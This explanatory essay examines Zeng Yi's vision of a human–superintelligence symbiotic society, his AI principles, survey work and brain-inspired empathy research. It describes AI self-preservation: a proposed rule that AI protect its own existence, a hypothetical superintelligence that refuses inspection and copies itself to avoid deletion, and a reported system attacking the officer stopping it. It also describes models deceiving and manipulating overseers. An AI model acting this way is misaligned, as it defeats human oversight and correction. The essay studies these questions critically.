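# Zeng Yi's vision of a symbiotic society of humans and superintelligence

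## Zeng Yi's career and the origins of his vision

Zeng Yi (曾毅), who signs his English-language papers Yi Zeng, is a researcher in artificial intelligence at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. He tries to build machines that work like brains, and he helps to write rules for AI, both in China and at the United Nations. His central idea joins the two kinds of work. Humans, he argues, can share a society with superintelligent machines to the benefit of both, provided that developers give those machines empathy and that humans change some of their own values too. He calls this a sustainable symbiotic society. He is no simple optimist about it, since he also warns that AI could replace humans and drive them extinct. (Two namesakes turn up in searches: a virologist, and a US-trained Yi Zeng who studies attacks on language models.)

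### Career

Zeng is a professor at the academy's Institute of Automation and heads its Brain-inspired Cognitive AI Lab. Brain-inspired AI is modeled on how nervous systems work and evolve, whereas today's chatbots learn mostly from huge amounts of human text. His group built BrainCog, a software engine for networks whose artificial neurons fire in pulses, as biological ones do. On his own page, Zeng says his long-term goal is artificial brains for "conscious living becomings" of human-level intelligence or beyond, in a future human-AI society. He means this awkward phrase literally. He wants to create something that is alive, and that engineering goal raises the question of how to live with it.

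Zeng works on ethics through several institutions, some of which he founded. Responsible AI UK's biographical page, *Professor Yi Zeng*, lists him as director of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, founding director of the Center for Long-term AI and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). He also sits on a World Health Organization expert group and two Chinese national committees, one on the governance of new AI and one on its ethics. In July 2026, the news site Guancha (观察者网) also gave him a newer title in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, a chair at Renmin University's Gaoling School of AI.

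Zeng's influence abroad came first through UNESCO. In March 2020 its director-general set up a 24-member expert group, including Zeng, to draft a global recommendation on AI ethics. Zeng then took part in the intergovernmental round as a representative of China, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022). All 193 member states adopted the text at the end of 2021. On 26 October 2023 the UN Secretary-General announced an advisory body on AI, and the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists Zeng as one of two members from China.

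### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that reaches the human level across all cognitive abilities. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans in all of them. Zeng calls both "strong AI", as Zeng and Sun (2023) explain in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. Requiring all abilities is a demanding standard, and not everyone finds it useful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that there is no clear finish line for AGI because abilities arrive unevenly. A system might master calculus before it can drive a car, for example. Such a system would not be AGI by Zeng's definition, even if it ran much of the economy.

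Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit human intentions and values. The familiar method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the answers that human raters prefer. Superalignment is the same task for systems much smarter than the humans who supervise them. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF will fail at this task because raters can't give good enough feedback to correct answers they are unable to judge.

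### The Beijing AI Principles

Zeng was the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 25 May 2019. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed them the same day. Most of the fifteen principles, such as privacy, fairness, transparency and informed consent, were common in similar lists at the time, but two are more relevant to Zeng's later work.

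The "Harmony and Cooperation" clause of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* calls for cooperation across disciplines, organisations and regions, to avoid a "malicious AI race" and to cope jointly with the impact of AI under the philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". This harmony is among people coping with AI, and the clause does not include AI as a party to it. Duty also runs one way elsewhere in the document, which states that AI research should serve humanity and conform to human values. By 2025 Zeng and his co-authors were calling such one-way alignment "fundamentally insufficient" for a symbiotic society, and he had come to think that his own 2019 clause covered at most half of what such a society needs.

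The other is the last of the fifteen, "Long-term Planning". It encourages continuous research on the potential risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, and "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature. It is weak as regulation because it sets no threshold, prohibits nothing and puts nobody in charge. But it put superintelligence into a text backed by China's leading universities, and Zeng and Sun recall that even two years later few people in China discussed AGI.

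### The talk of November 2020

Within eighteen months, Zeng had extended the idea of harmony to machines. He did so in a talk at a closed online meeting of Europe's national ethics councils, which the European Commission and the German Ethics Council hosted on 18 and 19 November 2020. The programme, in the German Ethics Council's *NEC-Forum* (2020), lists the talk under a neutral title about AI ethics and governance in China. His slides have a bolder title, which he had already used for a panel in Vienna two weeks earlier.

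In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng arranged the world's visions of AI between two poles, "Human Centric" and "Ecology/Cosmos Centric". He associated trustworthy AI with the European Union's expert group, human-centred AI with Stanford and Japan, beneficial AI with the Future of Life Institute, and friendly AI with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. He added "Harmonious AI", which he described as "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis", the phrase from the Beijing Principles. He had counted at least 76 sets of AI principles worldwide by the end of October 2020, none of which covered more than 70% of the topics at issue. He concluded that they should complete one another, and did not offer Harmonious AI as a replacement for the other visions.

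Zeng traced the idea of harmony to Confucius, around 500 BCE, and extended it in steps, from harmony within the self, the family and government to harmony among races and countries, and finally between humans and AI. He also cited the Japanese *wa*, a peaceful unity in which members put the community before their own interests, and the African philosophy of Ubuntu, "I am because we are". The step from humans to AI is by far the largest. According to one of his slides, a person with Ubuntu is diminished when others suffer humiliation or torture, but the slides don't explain why a machine would be.

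He was clear that no existing machine could be. His example was food delivery in China, where planning algorithms learned from the fastest riders how quickly orders could be delivered and set the other riders' time limits accordingly. Riders lost money if they fell behind, so they broke traffic rules to keep up, sometimes risking their lives. The systems, Zeng wrote, "do not know what it means to kill people". He quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose put into a machine is the one we really desire. Wiener was concerned with the person who sets the purpose, whereas Zeng was concerned that the machine cannot understand it. One could reply that the delivery firms needed only to relax their time limits, even if the machine understood nothing. That seems right for this case, but it is less reassuring when nobody foresees the harm.

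Another slide described a far future with "Super Intelligent Conscious Living Becomings", which arise as machines become more human and humans become more like machines. His symbiosis principles of 2023 set out rules for such a mixed society.

### Tool, partner or enemy

The same slides contain the scheme Zeng has returned to most often since, in which AI is a tool, a partner, or a competitor and enemy. In a 2024 interview with CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, he drew it as a triangle, with the tool at the top, the "quasi-member of society" on the left and the enemy on the right. He presented it again on 5 November 2025 at the Yenching Academy, a college of Peking University. He said there that the role AI ends up in depends partly on technical progress but more on how people choose to build it today.

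According to the Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi*, an account of that visit, he described current AI as only a tool, which processes information without understanding it. He then used ants to introduce the other roles. He observed that a chatbot asked about humans and ants will list the ways people can use ants, such as medicine, jam and feed. He suggested that humans might be to a superintelligence what ants are to humans, and asked whether listeners worried about how it would treat them had ever thought of protecting ants.

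The three roles are less distinct than they appear in the triangle. "Partner" and "enemy" both suggest something with a will of its own. But when a listener asked about imminent threats, Zeng described a system told to finish a computation "regardless of cost" that eliminates humans to get their computing resources. That system is a tool following a badly framed order, and it is as deadly as an enemy even though it has no ill will. He also described a military case, which he called true, in which a system tried to attack the officer who wanted to stop it. The account is weak evidence because it identifies neither the system nor the armed force.

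Zeng also holds that cultures differ in the role they expect AI to play. The 2020 slide puts the words "Most Countries in Western Society" next to competitors and enemies. He was gentler in the 2024 interview, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences republished as *What Lies Ahead As We Embrace AI?* (2024). There he said that people in different cultures perceive AI's role differently, and that AI, for now a tool, might eventually join society as a quasi-member. The interview's example is the 2017 guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, under which an AI must abide by the ethical rules written for humans if it is to become a member or quasi-member of society.

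Polls support this only in part. A Stanford study found that 84% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI, compared with 38% of Americans, according to openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind*. But Japan, which supplies the best example of AI as a fellow member of society, doesn't fit this pattern well. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes Japanese respondents as pessimistic about AI on several measures, much like those in some Western countries. Excitement is also a weak guide to the role people expect AI to play, since people can be very excited about a tool.

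### The 2021 survey

Between 18 May and 14 July 2021, Zeng and Kang Sun, a colleague at the Center for Long-term AI, surveyed people in China about strong AI through an anonymous online questionnaire of 13 questions. They asked whether strong AI can be achieved and when, whether anyone should develop it, whether it and humans can live in harmony, and whether it poses an existential risk. They collected 1,032 valid responses. More than 76% of the AI researchers and developers thought strong AI could be achieved, and other groups differed little. For the remaining questions, Zeng and Sun also reported the answers of 63 participants with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies.

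| Share agreeing | All respondents | Those with academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI should be developed | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68.4% | 72.1% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 68.5% | 69.4% |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | 69.0% | 75.8% |

(In another passage Zeng and Sun give the two coexistence figures for all respondents the other way round, a difference of half a point.)

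If everyone answered every question, the rows imply that at least 45% of the respondents wanted strong AI built while believing that it endangers human existence, and that at least 36% believed, as Zeng does, both that this danger exists and that harmony is possible. Some respondents wrote, as he would, that harmony will depend mainly on humans. But the survey asked only whether there is a risk, not how large it is, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could give the same answer as one who thinks it likely.

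The sample is the bigger difficulty. Zeng and Sun spread the questionnaire partly through friends and groups on WeChat, China's main messaging app, and people chose whether to take part. More than half of the participants worked in AI or other natural sciences. Scholars of the humanities and social sciences, the group least supportive of development at 63.6%, made up 5.3% of the total, or about 55 people. The results therefore can't represent Chinese opinion at large. The timing results are weaker still. Zeng and Sun reported that 89% chose a date up to and including "after 2120", and compared this with a foreign survey in which AI researchers put the 90% mark at about 2109. But "after 2120" is open-ended, so the 89% includes everyone who thinks strong AI will come at some point.

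Later figures suggest something similar, though they concern AI in general rather than strong AI. In the Chinese part of *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, agreement with statements about AI's benefits averaged 5.2 on a seven-point scale and agreement with statements about its risks averaged 4.6, both above the midpoint.

Zeng and Sun concluded that preventing strong AI would go against the majority in their survey. That is true, but the views of a majority of people reached through WeChat settle little about what China should build, let alone humanity. Their other argument, which does not depend on the survey results, is that nobody can guarantee that solutions to the ethical problems of strong AI will be ready before it arrives, so the research has to start before strong AI exists.

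## The symbiotic society: its members, its rules and the argument for harmony

Zeng acted on that conclusion in 2023, when he published *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* with Sun and another colleague, Enmeng Lu. It sets out rules for the sustainable symbiotic society, whose most powerful members do not exist yet.

### Living AI

Living AI is Zeng's term for future AI that has a self and counts as a form of life, as opposed to a tool that processes information. In 2023 he and his co-drafters wrote that AGI and superintelligence "have life". They called present systems "machine intelligence", which they considered lifeless however intelligent it seems. By February 2026 Zeng had raised the threshold to superintelligence. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he described AGI as an information-processing tool with very general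 abilities and kept the phrase "life-like entity" for superintelligence, which he expects to develop its own consciousness.

The move has practical consequences, because AGI would presumably come first. Under the 2023 rules an AGI has a claim to privacy and to continued existence, while a tool has neither and can be switched off by its owner at will. The test for life is also unclear. The 2023 text defines AGI and superintelligence only by their cognitive abilities, and matching humans at every mental task does not obviously make a machine alive.

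In *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI*, Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi doubt that biological words such as symbiosis suit machines. They argue that language models learn and improve but, unlike living things, do not strive to go on existing. One of Zeng's rules would design this striving into AGI and superintelligence by requiring them to protect their own existence. This would make them more like organisms, but also harder to switch off.

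### The members

The society has at least nine forms of life, and Zeng's group leaves the list open. Five intelligent forms make up what they call its "human-based" core.

| Origin | In the core | Outside the core |
|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution | Humans | Non-human animals, plants |
| Extension of humans | Humans with augmented intelligence, digital humans | |
| AI inspired by humans | AGI, superintelligence | |
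| AI inspired by other life | | Artificial animals, artificial plants |

Humans with augmented intelligence extend their minds with technology such as brain-computer interfaces. Digital humans are copies of people in software, which would require a future method of uploading a mind. Today's chatbots count as machine intelligence, which serves the others, and are not members.

Zeng and his co-drafters hold that augmented and digital humans are still essentially human, so three of the five core members are human by definition. Taken literally, this has the odd implication that humanity would not go extinct if every biological person died and the digital copies lived on.

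Zeng still bases the harmony of this society on Confucius, the Japanese *wa* and Ubuntu, as he did in 2020. *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, a later set of slides, added models for the AI itself, which should resemble the exemplary person of Confucianism, the Taoist "man of pure soul" and the Buddha. Zeng also quoted a Chinese idiom about people pulling together to cross a river, which he glossed as being on Noah's ark. The image suits people, who would all sink with the boat, but a superintelligence with its own power stations and chip factories might not share their fate.

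### The rules

There are eleven principles for AGI and superintelligence, six for humans and five for both. Some of the eleven are instructions to developers to model AI on natural intelligence and give it consciousness and emotions. Five subjects matter most for how the society would work.

**Empathy.** AGI and superintelligence should equal or surpass humans in empathy and altruism. The empathy principle for humans is a version of the golden rule: they should not do to other forms of life what they would not want done to themselves.

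Under the safety rule, AGI and superintelligence must not harm humans or stand by while humans come to harm, unless obeying the rule would endanger human society. The rule closely resembles Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Its exception is wide, because an AI could conclude that it must hurt someone to protect society.

**Existence.** AGI and superintelligence should protect their own existence as long as they do not endanger that of humans or other intelligent beings. They lose this protection if they break the law and a legal decision goes against them. Humans should not threaten the survival of these AIs as groups for humanity's benefit, unless the groups pose an extreme existential risk.

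**Privacy.** An AI needs a person's explicit informed consent before it uses or shares private information. Humans must respect the privacy of AGI and superintelligence too, but only while the AI poses no "actual challenge to human safety".

AI must obey the law, and humans must adapt the law to a society with several kinds of members. Humans and AI should develop these laws together, so an AI would help write the rules that bind it.

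### A superintelligence under suspicion

Suppose a superintelligence that runs a group of laboratories starts ordering equipment that could also produce a pathogen. Its human supervisors ask to inspect its plans. It refuses, citing its privacy, and they consider deleting it.

The privacy rules only partly support the supervisors. The exception requires an actual challenge to human safety, but the supervisors have only a suspicion, and they would need the inspection to find out whether it is right. Other clauses require the AI to explain itself well enough to gain trust where its privacy touches human concerns, and give humans, as its creators, a duty to check and verify what they have built. The AI would therefore break the rules if it flatly refused, but not if it gave a polished explanation, which a superintelligence could produce whether or not it was true.

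Deletion is harder to justify. The clause on extreme existential risk applies to whole groups of AIs, not to a single suspect. The closest rule for a single AI is the one on existence, which would allow the supervisors to delete it only after a breach of the law and a legal decision. Refusing an inspection is a breach only if some law grants the right to inspect. In the meantime, the AI could copy itself to another data centre. The wording seems to allow this, since copying alone endangers nobody.

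Zeng and his co-drafters do not specify in the principles who judges the risk. They name no court or inspector and set no standard of proof. Nor do they provide for suspending an AI during an investigation, which would be the natural compromise because a suspension can be reversed. They present the text as a first design for others to improve, but the rules would matter most in a dispute like this, and both sides could cite them in support.

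Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives a simpler answer in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025). Yang holds that a superintelligence should treat humans as ends and shut down if they order it to, without trying to talk them out of it or copying itself. This is safer for humans, though Yang doesn't specify which humans may give the order. And if the AI is alive, as Zeng expects, shutting it down may kill it to prevent harm it would never have caused.

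### Will superintelligence be kind?

Zeng's argument that such a society would be peaceful starts from a forecast in the 2023 principles that superintelligence will probably far surpass humans in empathy and altruism. The reasoning is that superintelligence surpasses humans in every cognitive ability, and social intelligence is one of them. The problem is that empathy can mean either working out what another person feels or caring about it. The first is a cognitive skill, but someone can have it without caring, as a good con man does.

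The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already put this objection in a general form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a highly intelligent mind would not necessarily discover that cruelty is wrong and give it up. Bostrom cited David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom added that the thesis holds even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough desire might override the moral belief, or high intelligence might not bring the belief with it.

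Bostrom's thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee kindness. It concerns only what is possible, so it does not show that an uncaring superintelligence is likely, and it leaves room for developers to build a kind one. Zeng could reply by counting altruism as a cognitive ability, which would make superintelligence altruistic by definition. But a system that outwitted everyone and cared for no one would be just as dangerous even if it did not count as a superintelligence.

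Zeng no longer seems to rely on the forecast, so this part of his argument now depends on whether developers can build empathy and altruism into AI. Even in 2023 he listed both among the things developers should build in, which would be unnecessary if they came with intelligence. Two years later, Zeng and colleagues conceded that an AI with a strong theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and feel, could use it to deceive and manipulate its overseers. In the 2026 interview he asked what would happen if superintelligence turned out "super-malevolent" rather than "super-altruistic".

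Good engineering might not be enough either. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) disputes the assumption that cooperation will arrive with greater capability, as better reasoning and coding have. It argues that a society can settle into any of several stable arrangements, some much worse than others, and that cooperation is the process of negotiating a good one. A system with exactly the values its makers specified can still make things worse once it acts among others who adapt to it.

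### New values and a claim to rights

Zeng and colleagues also argue that superintelligence will be able and willing to improve on a human-centred value system, and that it will ask for rights of its own, such as privacy, dignity and existence. Its willingness is less certain than its ability. Bostrom pointed out that an agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. By this reasoning, an AI that began with human-centred values would try to keep them. He allowed for exceptions, including an agent that wants to become more compassionate, and Zeng's ideal AI might be one.

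The claim to rights is easier to believe, but it proves little. As Bostrom also argued, almost any agent with a long-term goal has a reason to keep existing so that it can pursue the goal. An AI might therefore demand a right to exist without being alive or having any dignity to defend, and humans would still have to work out whether the demand deserved respect.

In the 2025 paper, Zeng and his co-authors see no reason why superintelligence should keep to conventional human values, yet a few lines later they envision one that "remains fundamentally human-centric". They seem to mean that it would still care about people but discard human bias and selfishness. That is coherent, but it leaves the AI to decide which human values are biases.

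### Kindness in return for kindness

The next step in the argument relates to the question about ants that Zeng asked his listeners at the Yenching Academy. He and his colleagues argue that how humans live with nature and with AI will determine how superintelligence sees and treats humans. If people cannot live in harmony with existing life, the risk grows that superintelligence will not live in harmony with them.

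One way this could work is by example, which is plausible because AI models learn from records of human conduct. But humans would set a mixed example even if they followed Zeng's own rules. Under the principle on respect for life, humans should practise "humane and sustainable exploitation" of animals and plants. Few people would want a superintelligence to apply that standard to them, so the clause is hard to reconcile with the golden rule that follows it.

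The other way is reciprocity, in which AI treats humans well because humans treat it well. This is common between equals but much less reliable when one side is far stronger. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, use evolutionary and game theory to argue that humans and AI could form a harmonious society. Lo and Zhao, two researchers at MIT, show more clearly how much that depends on conditions, using a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026).

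In their model, families of AI systems compete to multiply. An "aligned" system uses some of its resources to help humans, while a "self-directed" one uses everything to copy itself. Helping humans gives a family no competitive advantage by itself, because a healthier human population benefits every AI family, including those that contributed nothing. It becomes an advantage only because systems that share software and hardware can all fail together and then need humans to restore them. If humans restore the helpful systems first, helping humans insures a system against such failures.

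Lo and Zhao found that when restoration is all that humans provide, natural selection favours no helpfulness at all if humans are too poor at telling helpful systems from the rest. The same happens, even with perfect human judgment, once AI can restore itself well enough. Humans may also stop judging AI, since doing so takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Even if some helpfulness survives, it may not be enough to keep humans alive. The systems in the model neither like nor dislike humans, so the model does not count against an AI that truly cares. But it does suggest that treating an AI well will not secure good treatment in return once the AI no longer needs people.

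Bostrom expressed the worry about unequal power by comparing humanity's future under superintelligence to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans. Zeng and colleagues reply that gorillas have no effective way to shape human behaviour, whereas humans still have the chance to shape how superintelligence works. That is right as long as humans are building it. But the argument supports careful design now, and it gives little support to the hope that a finished superintelligence will repay kindness.

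A different Chinese proposal is meant to preserve the dependence. Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for "value symbiosis" without citing Zeng. Xia Yonghong, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, starts from machines' failure to grasp what people leave unsaid. He thinks machines will need vulnerable bodies and needs of their own to acquire common sense. But such machines would form their own values, possibly hostile ones. He therefore proposes two principles: mutual benefit, in which each side's flourishing is a condition of the other's, and mutual recognition, in which each accepts that the other has value in itself.

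To secure mutual benefit, Xia would give humans and machines separate niches, because two species that live off the same resources tend to drive each other out. Machines might prefer dusty deserts, lay bricks and process data, while people write poems, do philosophy and produce the electricity that the machines need. Xia would also bar superintelligence from controlling the production of every resource or becoming more general than humans. Xia takes the problem of power more seriously than Zeng does, and the proposal fits what Lo and Zhao found about dependence. But an AI no more general than humans would hardly be superintelligence in Zeng's sense, and the division of labour may not last, since chatbots already write poems.

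The two also differ about values. Zeng wants a common set, while Xia wants many human and machine communities to keep their own values and recognise one another's, somewhat as peoples with different religions can.

### Writing values together

In Zeng's proposal, which he calls super co-alignment, humans and superintelligence would shape shared values together and adapt to each other. He thinks adapting will be harder for humans, because AI that can evolve by itself adapts quickly while human minds change slowly. In his view, the society will need beneficial humans as well as "beneficial AI".

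Zeng and colleagues write that there is no guarantee that AGI and superintelligence will live in harmony with humans. They see "good reasons" for harmony if humans manage to design and adopt the shared values with them, but failure on either side would mean failure overall. This still leaves room for worry, because an agent acts on a good reason only if it cares about that reason. The conclusion therefore depends again on whether developers can build an AI that cares.

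Co-written values also raise a problem that one-way alignment does not have in the same form. If human values are supposed to change, nobody can tell from the final agreement whether the AI persuaded people or manipulated them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls the general effect "performative target shift", in which AI systems change the preferences and values by which people judge them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report from Fudan University, warn that repeated contact with AI can gradually reshape a user's thinking, feelings and value judgments. A superintelligence would presumably be far better than a chatbot at reshaping them.

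Zeng's rules address manipulation. Humans and AI must respect each other's autonomous choices and must not fool one another, and the more intelligent party must find ways to communicate that the other can follow. These are good rules for an honest superintelligence, but a dishonest one would ignore them. The 2025 paper therefore adds constraints and real-time human oversight, and proposes that the oversight rest on a "human-centered ultimate decision".

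It is hard to see how humans can have the ultimate decision over values they write jointly with superintelligence. If humans can veto any change, superintelligence is an adviser rather than a co-author. Perhaps Zeng means that humans decide while AI is still weak and share the decision later, since he and his colleagues stress setting up safeguards while AI is still controllable. But then human control would end just as AI became most dangerous. He might instead reserve a few matters, such as human safety, for humans alone and leave the rest open to negotiation. That seems the most workable version, though the paper does not spell it out.

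Yang and colleagues explicitly give humans a veto. They propose a two-way contract between humans and AI, under which the system suspends any conflict and passes it to humans for the final decision. They acknowledge that contracts traditionally assume roughly equal parties, which humans and AI are not. A veto protects people only if their judgment remains independent of the AI. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), which also treats alignment as a two-way process, recommends value checks for humans as well as machines. One such check would be to ask people who have had little contact with the AI whether they accept the new values, but such people might be hard to find in a society that includes superintelligence.

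## Moral AI: building empathy into machines

The case for harmony depends on whether developers can build an AI that cares about people. Zeng thinks the usual way of training AI can't produce one, however good the human raters are. His laboratory has been working on an alternative since at least 2018.

### Why Zeng rejects RLHF

Zeng and colleagues worry that raters cannot judge a superintelligence, and they have similar concerns about newer methods. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Researchers have used a model of about GPT-2's level to bring out much of GPT-4's ability. But the stronger model may learn to deceive its supervisor, and a real superintelligence might have no motive to remain a learner. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers, but people still set the guidelines.

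Zeng's deeper objection draws on the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529), who summed up his ethics in four sentences. The first three say that the mind in itself has neither good nor evil, that both appear once intentions form, and that conscience tells them apart. The fourth is about doing good and removing evil. Zeng and his co-authors apply the first three to AI. An untrained model contains neither good nor evil, training on human data puts both into it, and RLHF is then meant to make it know one from the other. They think RLHF fails because knowing comes from understanding, while current AI only processes information.

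Wang also taught that knowledge and action are one, a doctrine that appears on Zeng's slides. Zeng could use it to argue that a chatbot that recites what is right and then does wrong lacks moral knowledge. But the doctrine also seems to imply that a machine that reliably acts well has moral knowledge. Wang thought this knowledge was innate, so the analogy doesn't explain how a machine could acquire it.

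Zeng argues that AI needs a self to understand, because understanding requires thinking and thinking requires a self, which he says current AI lacks. He relies on René Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". If whatever thinks is an "I", then something that is not an "I" doesn't think. He adds that "you think, therefore you are" does not follow, so people cannot give a chatbot a self by describing it as thinking.

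The logic is valid, but the word "I" changes meaning. Descartes arrived at his "I" while doubting that he had a body, and he meant only whatever was doing the thinking. Zeng's self begins with perceiving a body. Descartes therefore gives no reason to believe that a machine needs that kind of self to think.

### Does understanding need a self?

Zeng's own paper contains some of the evidence against this step. To warn about deception, he and his colleagues cite a study in which language models could grasp false beliefs and induce them in other agents. It is hard to see how a system could do this without understanding, in some sense, what the other agent believes.

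In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), researchers altered the internal activity of language models so that they attributed more of a mind to themselves. The models' accuracy on tests of theory of mind and reasoning did not change. Zeng could reply that neither the original nor the altered models had a self, since a model can claim to have one without having it. Still, the result suggests that a model's view of its own mind can vary independently of its skill at reasoning about other minds.

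It is also unsettled whether current models lack a self in every sense. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that AI is incapable of self-recognition, which supports Zeng's view, but *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models have some awareness of their own behaviour.

Zeng could also say that all of this is still information processing, because real understanding involves experience. That may be true, but then nothing a machine does could count as evidence against his claim, and the claim no longer predicts that a model trained by RLHF will behave badly. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a system can know what hurts people and not care.

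### The ladder to moral AI

Zeng wants to build caring into AI from the bottom up. He and his colleagues follow the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to mammals' care for their offspring, which evolution extended to mates, kin and groups. Distress at separation and pleasure in affection and approval maintained these bonds. AI has no such evolutionary history, so its developers would have to supply the equivalent in stages.

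The lowest stage is the self, which includes perceiving one's own body, accumulating experience, recognising how one's actions affect others and knowing what one can do. Next come theory of mind, which Zeng also calls cognitive empathy, and affective empathy, in which another's feeling produces a matching or responsive feeling in the observer. This requires the AI to tell itself from others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same distinction to separate empathy from emotional contagion, in which someone catches a feeling without registering whose it was. Zeng expects altruism and moral intuition to develop from empathy, followed by moral reasoning and finally moral decisions that nobody has to impose.

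Getting from empathy to morality is harder than the ladder suggests. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, is sympathetic to the approach but notes that affective empathy can favour one's own group. An AI with this bias would be poorly suited to protecting humans, because it would feel most for those who resembled it. Affective empathy can also lead people to relieve their own discomfort instead of helping.

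### BrainCog and the robots

Zeng's laboratory has done most of its experiments on the lower stages, many of them with spiking neural networks. A unit in an ordinary artificial network passes on a number, while a spiking neuron builds up a voltage *V* from its input *I* and fires a pulse when the voltage reaches a threshold. In a common model the voltage follows τ d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *I*, so without new input it leaks away at a speed set by τ. The timing of the pulses can therefore carry information. A common learning rule strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed.

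*Brain-Cog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes BrainCog, which supplies neurons and learning rules of this kind as building blocks. Its circuits correspond to 28 areas of the mammalian brain and cover perception, decisions, movement, knowledge and social cognition.

The studies on the ladder are small. In the mirror test, a robot picks out its own reflection by comparing the movement it sees with the movement it predicts from its own actions (BrainCog, *Mirror Test*). *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion* (Zhao, Lu and Zeng, 2023) deals with the illusion in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own. In that study, an iCub humanoid saw its hand on a screen, rotated by some angle. At 12 degrees the robot acted as if its hand were where the screen showed it, and at 45 degrees it relied entirely on its internal sense of position. *A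 Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) applied its model to a humanoid robot in false-belief tasks, which test whether one can tell that somebody else's belief is wrong.

*A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network* (Feng and Zeng, 2022) describes a Nao robot with "pain" neurons that fire when its sensors contradict its predictions about its body. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) describes a rescue experiment run only in simulation. An agent turned red when injured and learned to associate the colour with its own pain. When it later saw another agent turn red, its own pain neurons fired, and it learned to press a switch that let the other escape.

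The rescuer acts to end its own pain, and in that simulated world the way to do that was to press the switch. A more capable agent might find other ways, such as looking away or stopping the victim from turning red. A separate doubt concerns the mirror robot, which has a rudimentary self in Zeng's sense but surely understands far less than a chatbot. An agent can therefore reach the lowest stage of the ladder without gaining much understanding.

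### Sima Guang smashes the vat

In a Chinese story, the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen into it. Tong, Lu and colleagues, including Zeng, turned the story into a test in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025).

The world is a seven-by-five grid with walls, a goal and vats. In some versions, a person is trapped in one of the vats, represented by a second agent that never moves. The learning agent sees the whole grid. It can move in four directions, do nothing, or smash, which breaks every vat next to it. It earns 1.00 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 at each step. This task reward doesn't include a bonus for rescuing the person or a penalty for breaking a vat.

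If the agent walks into a vat, it stays there until the episode ends. Tong and colleagues included this rule so that the agent could learn from its own experience what it means to be trapped.

Besides the real task, the agent learns about 30 imaginary ones on the same grid, each with random rewards between 0 and 1. For each imaginary task *i* it estimates a value Qᵢ(s, a), the future reward within reach if it takes action a in state s. Inside a vat it can reach almost nothing, so the values there should be low whatever the rewards are. Tong and colleagues build two terms from these values and add them to the task reward r:

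Side-effect penalty: P(s, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|

Empathy reward: E(s, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ [Qᵢ(z, a) − Qᵢ(z, ∅)]

Total reward: R(s, a) = [r(s, a) − αP(s, a) + βE(s, a)] / [(α + β)/2]

N is the number of imaginary tasks, ∅ means doing nothing, z is the other person's state, and α and β are weights. Both terms compare an action with inaction. The penalty counts only the agent's losses, such as imaginary rewards it can never obtain once a vat is broken. The empathy reward counts both gains and losses for the other person, whose state the agent judges by the values it learned for itself.

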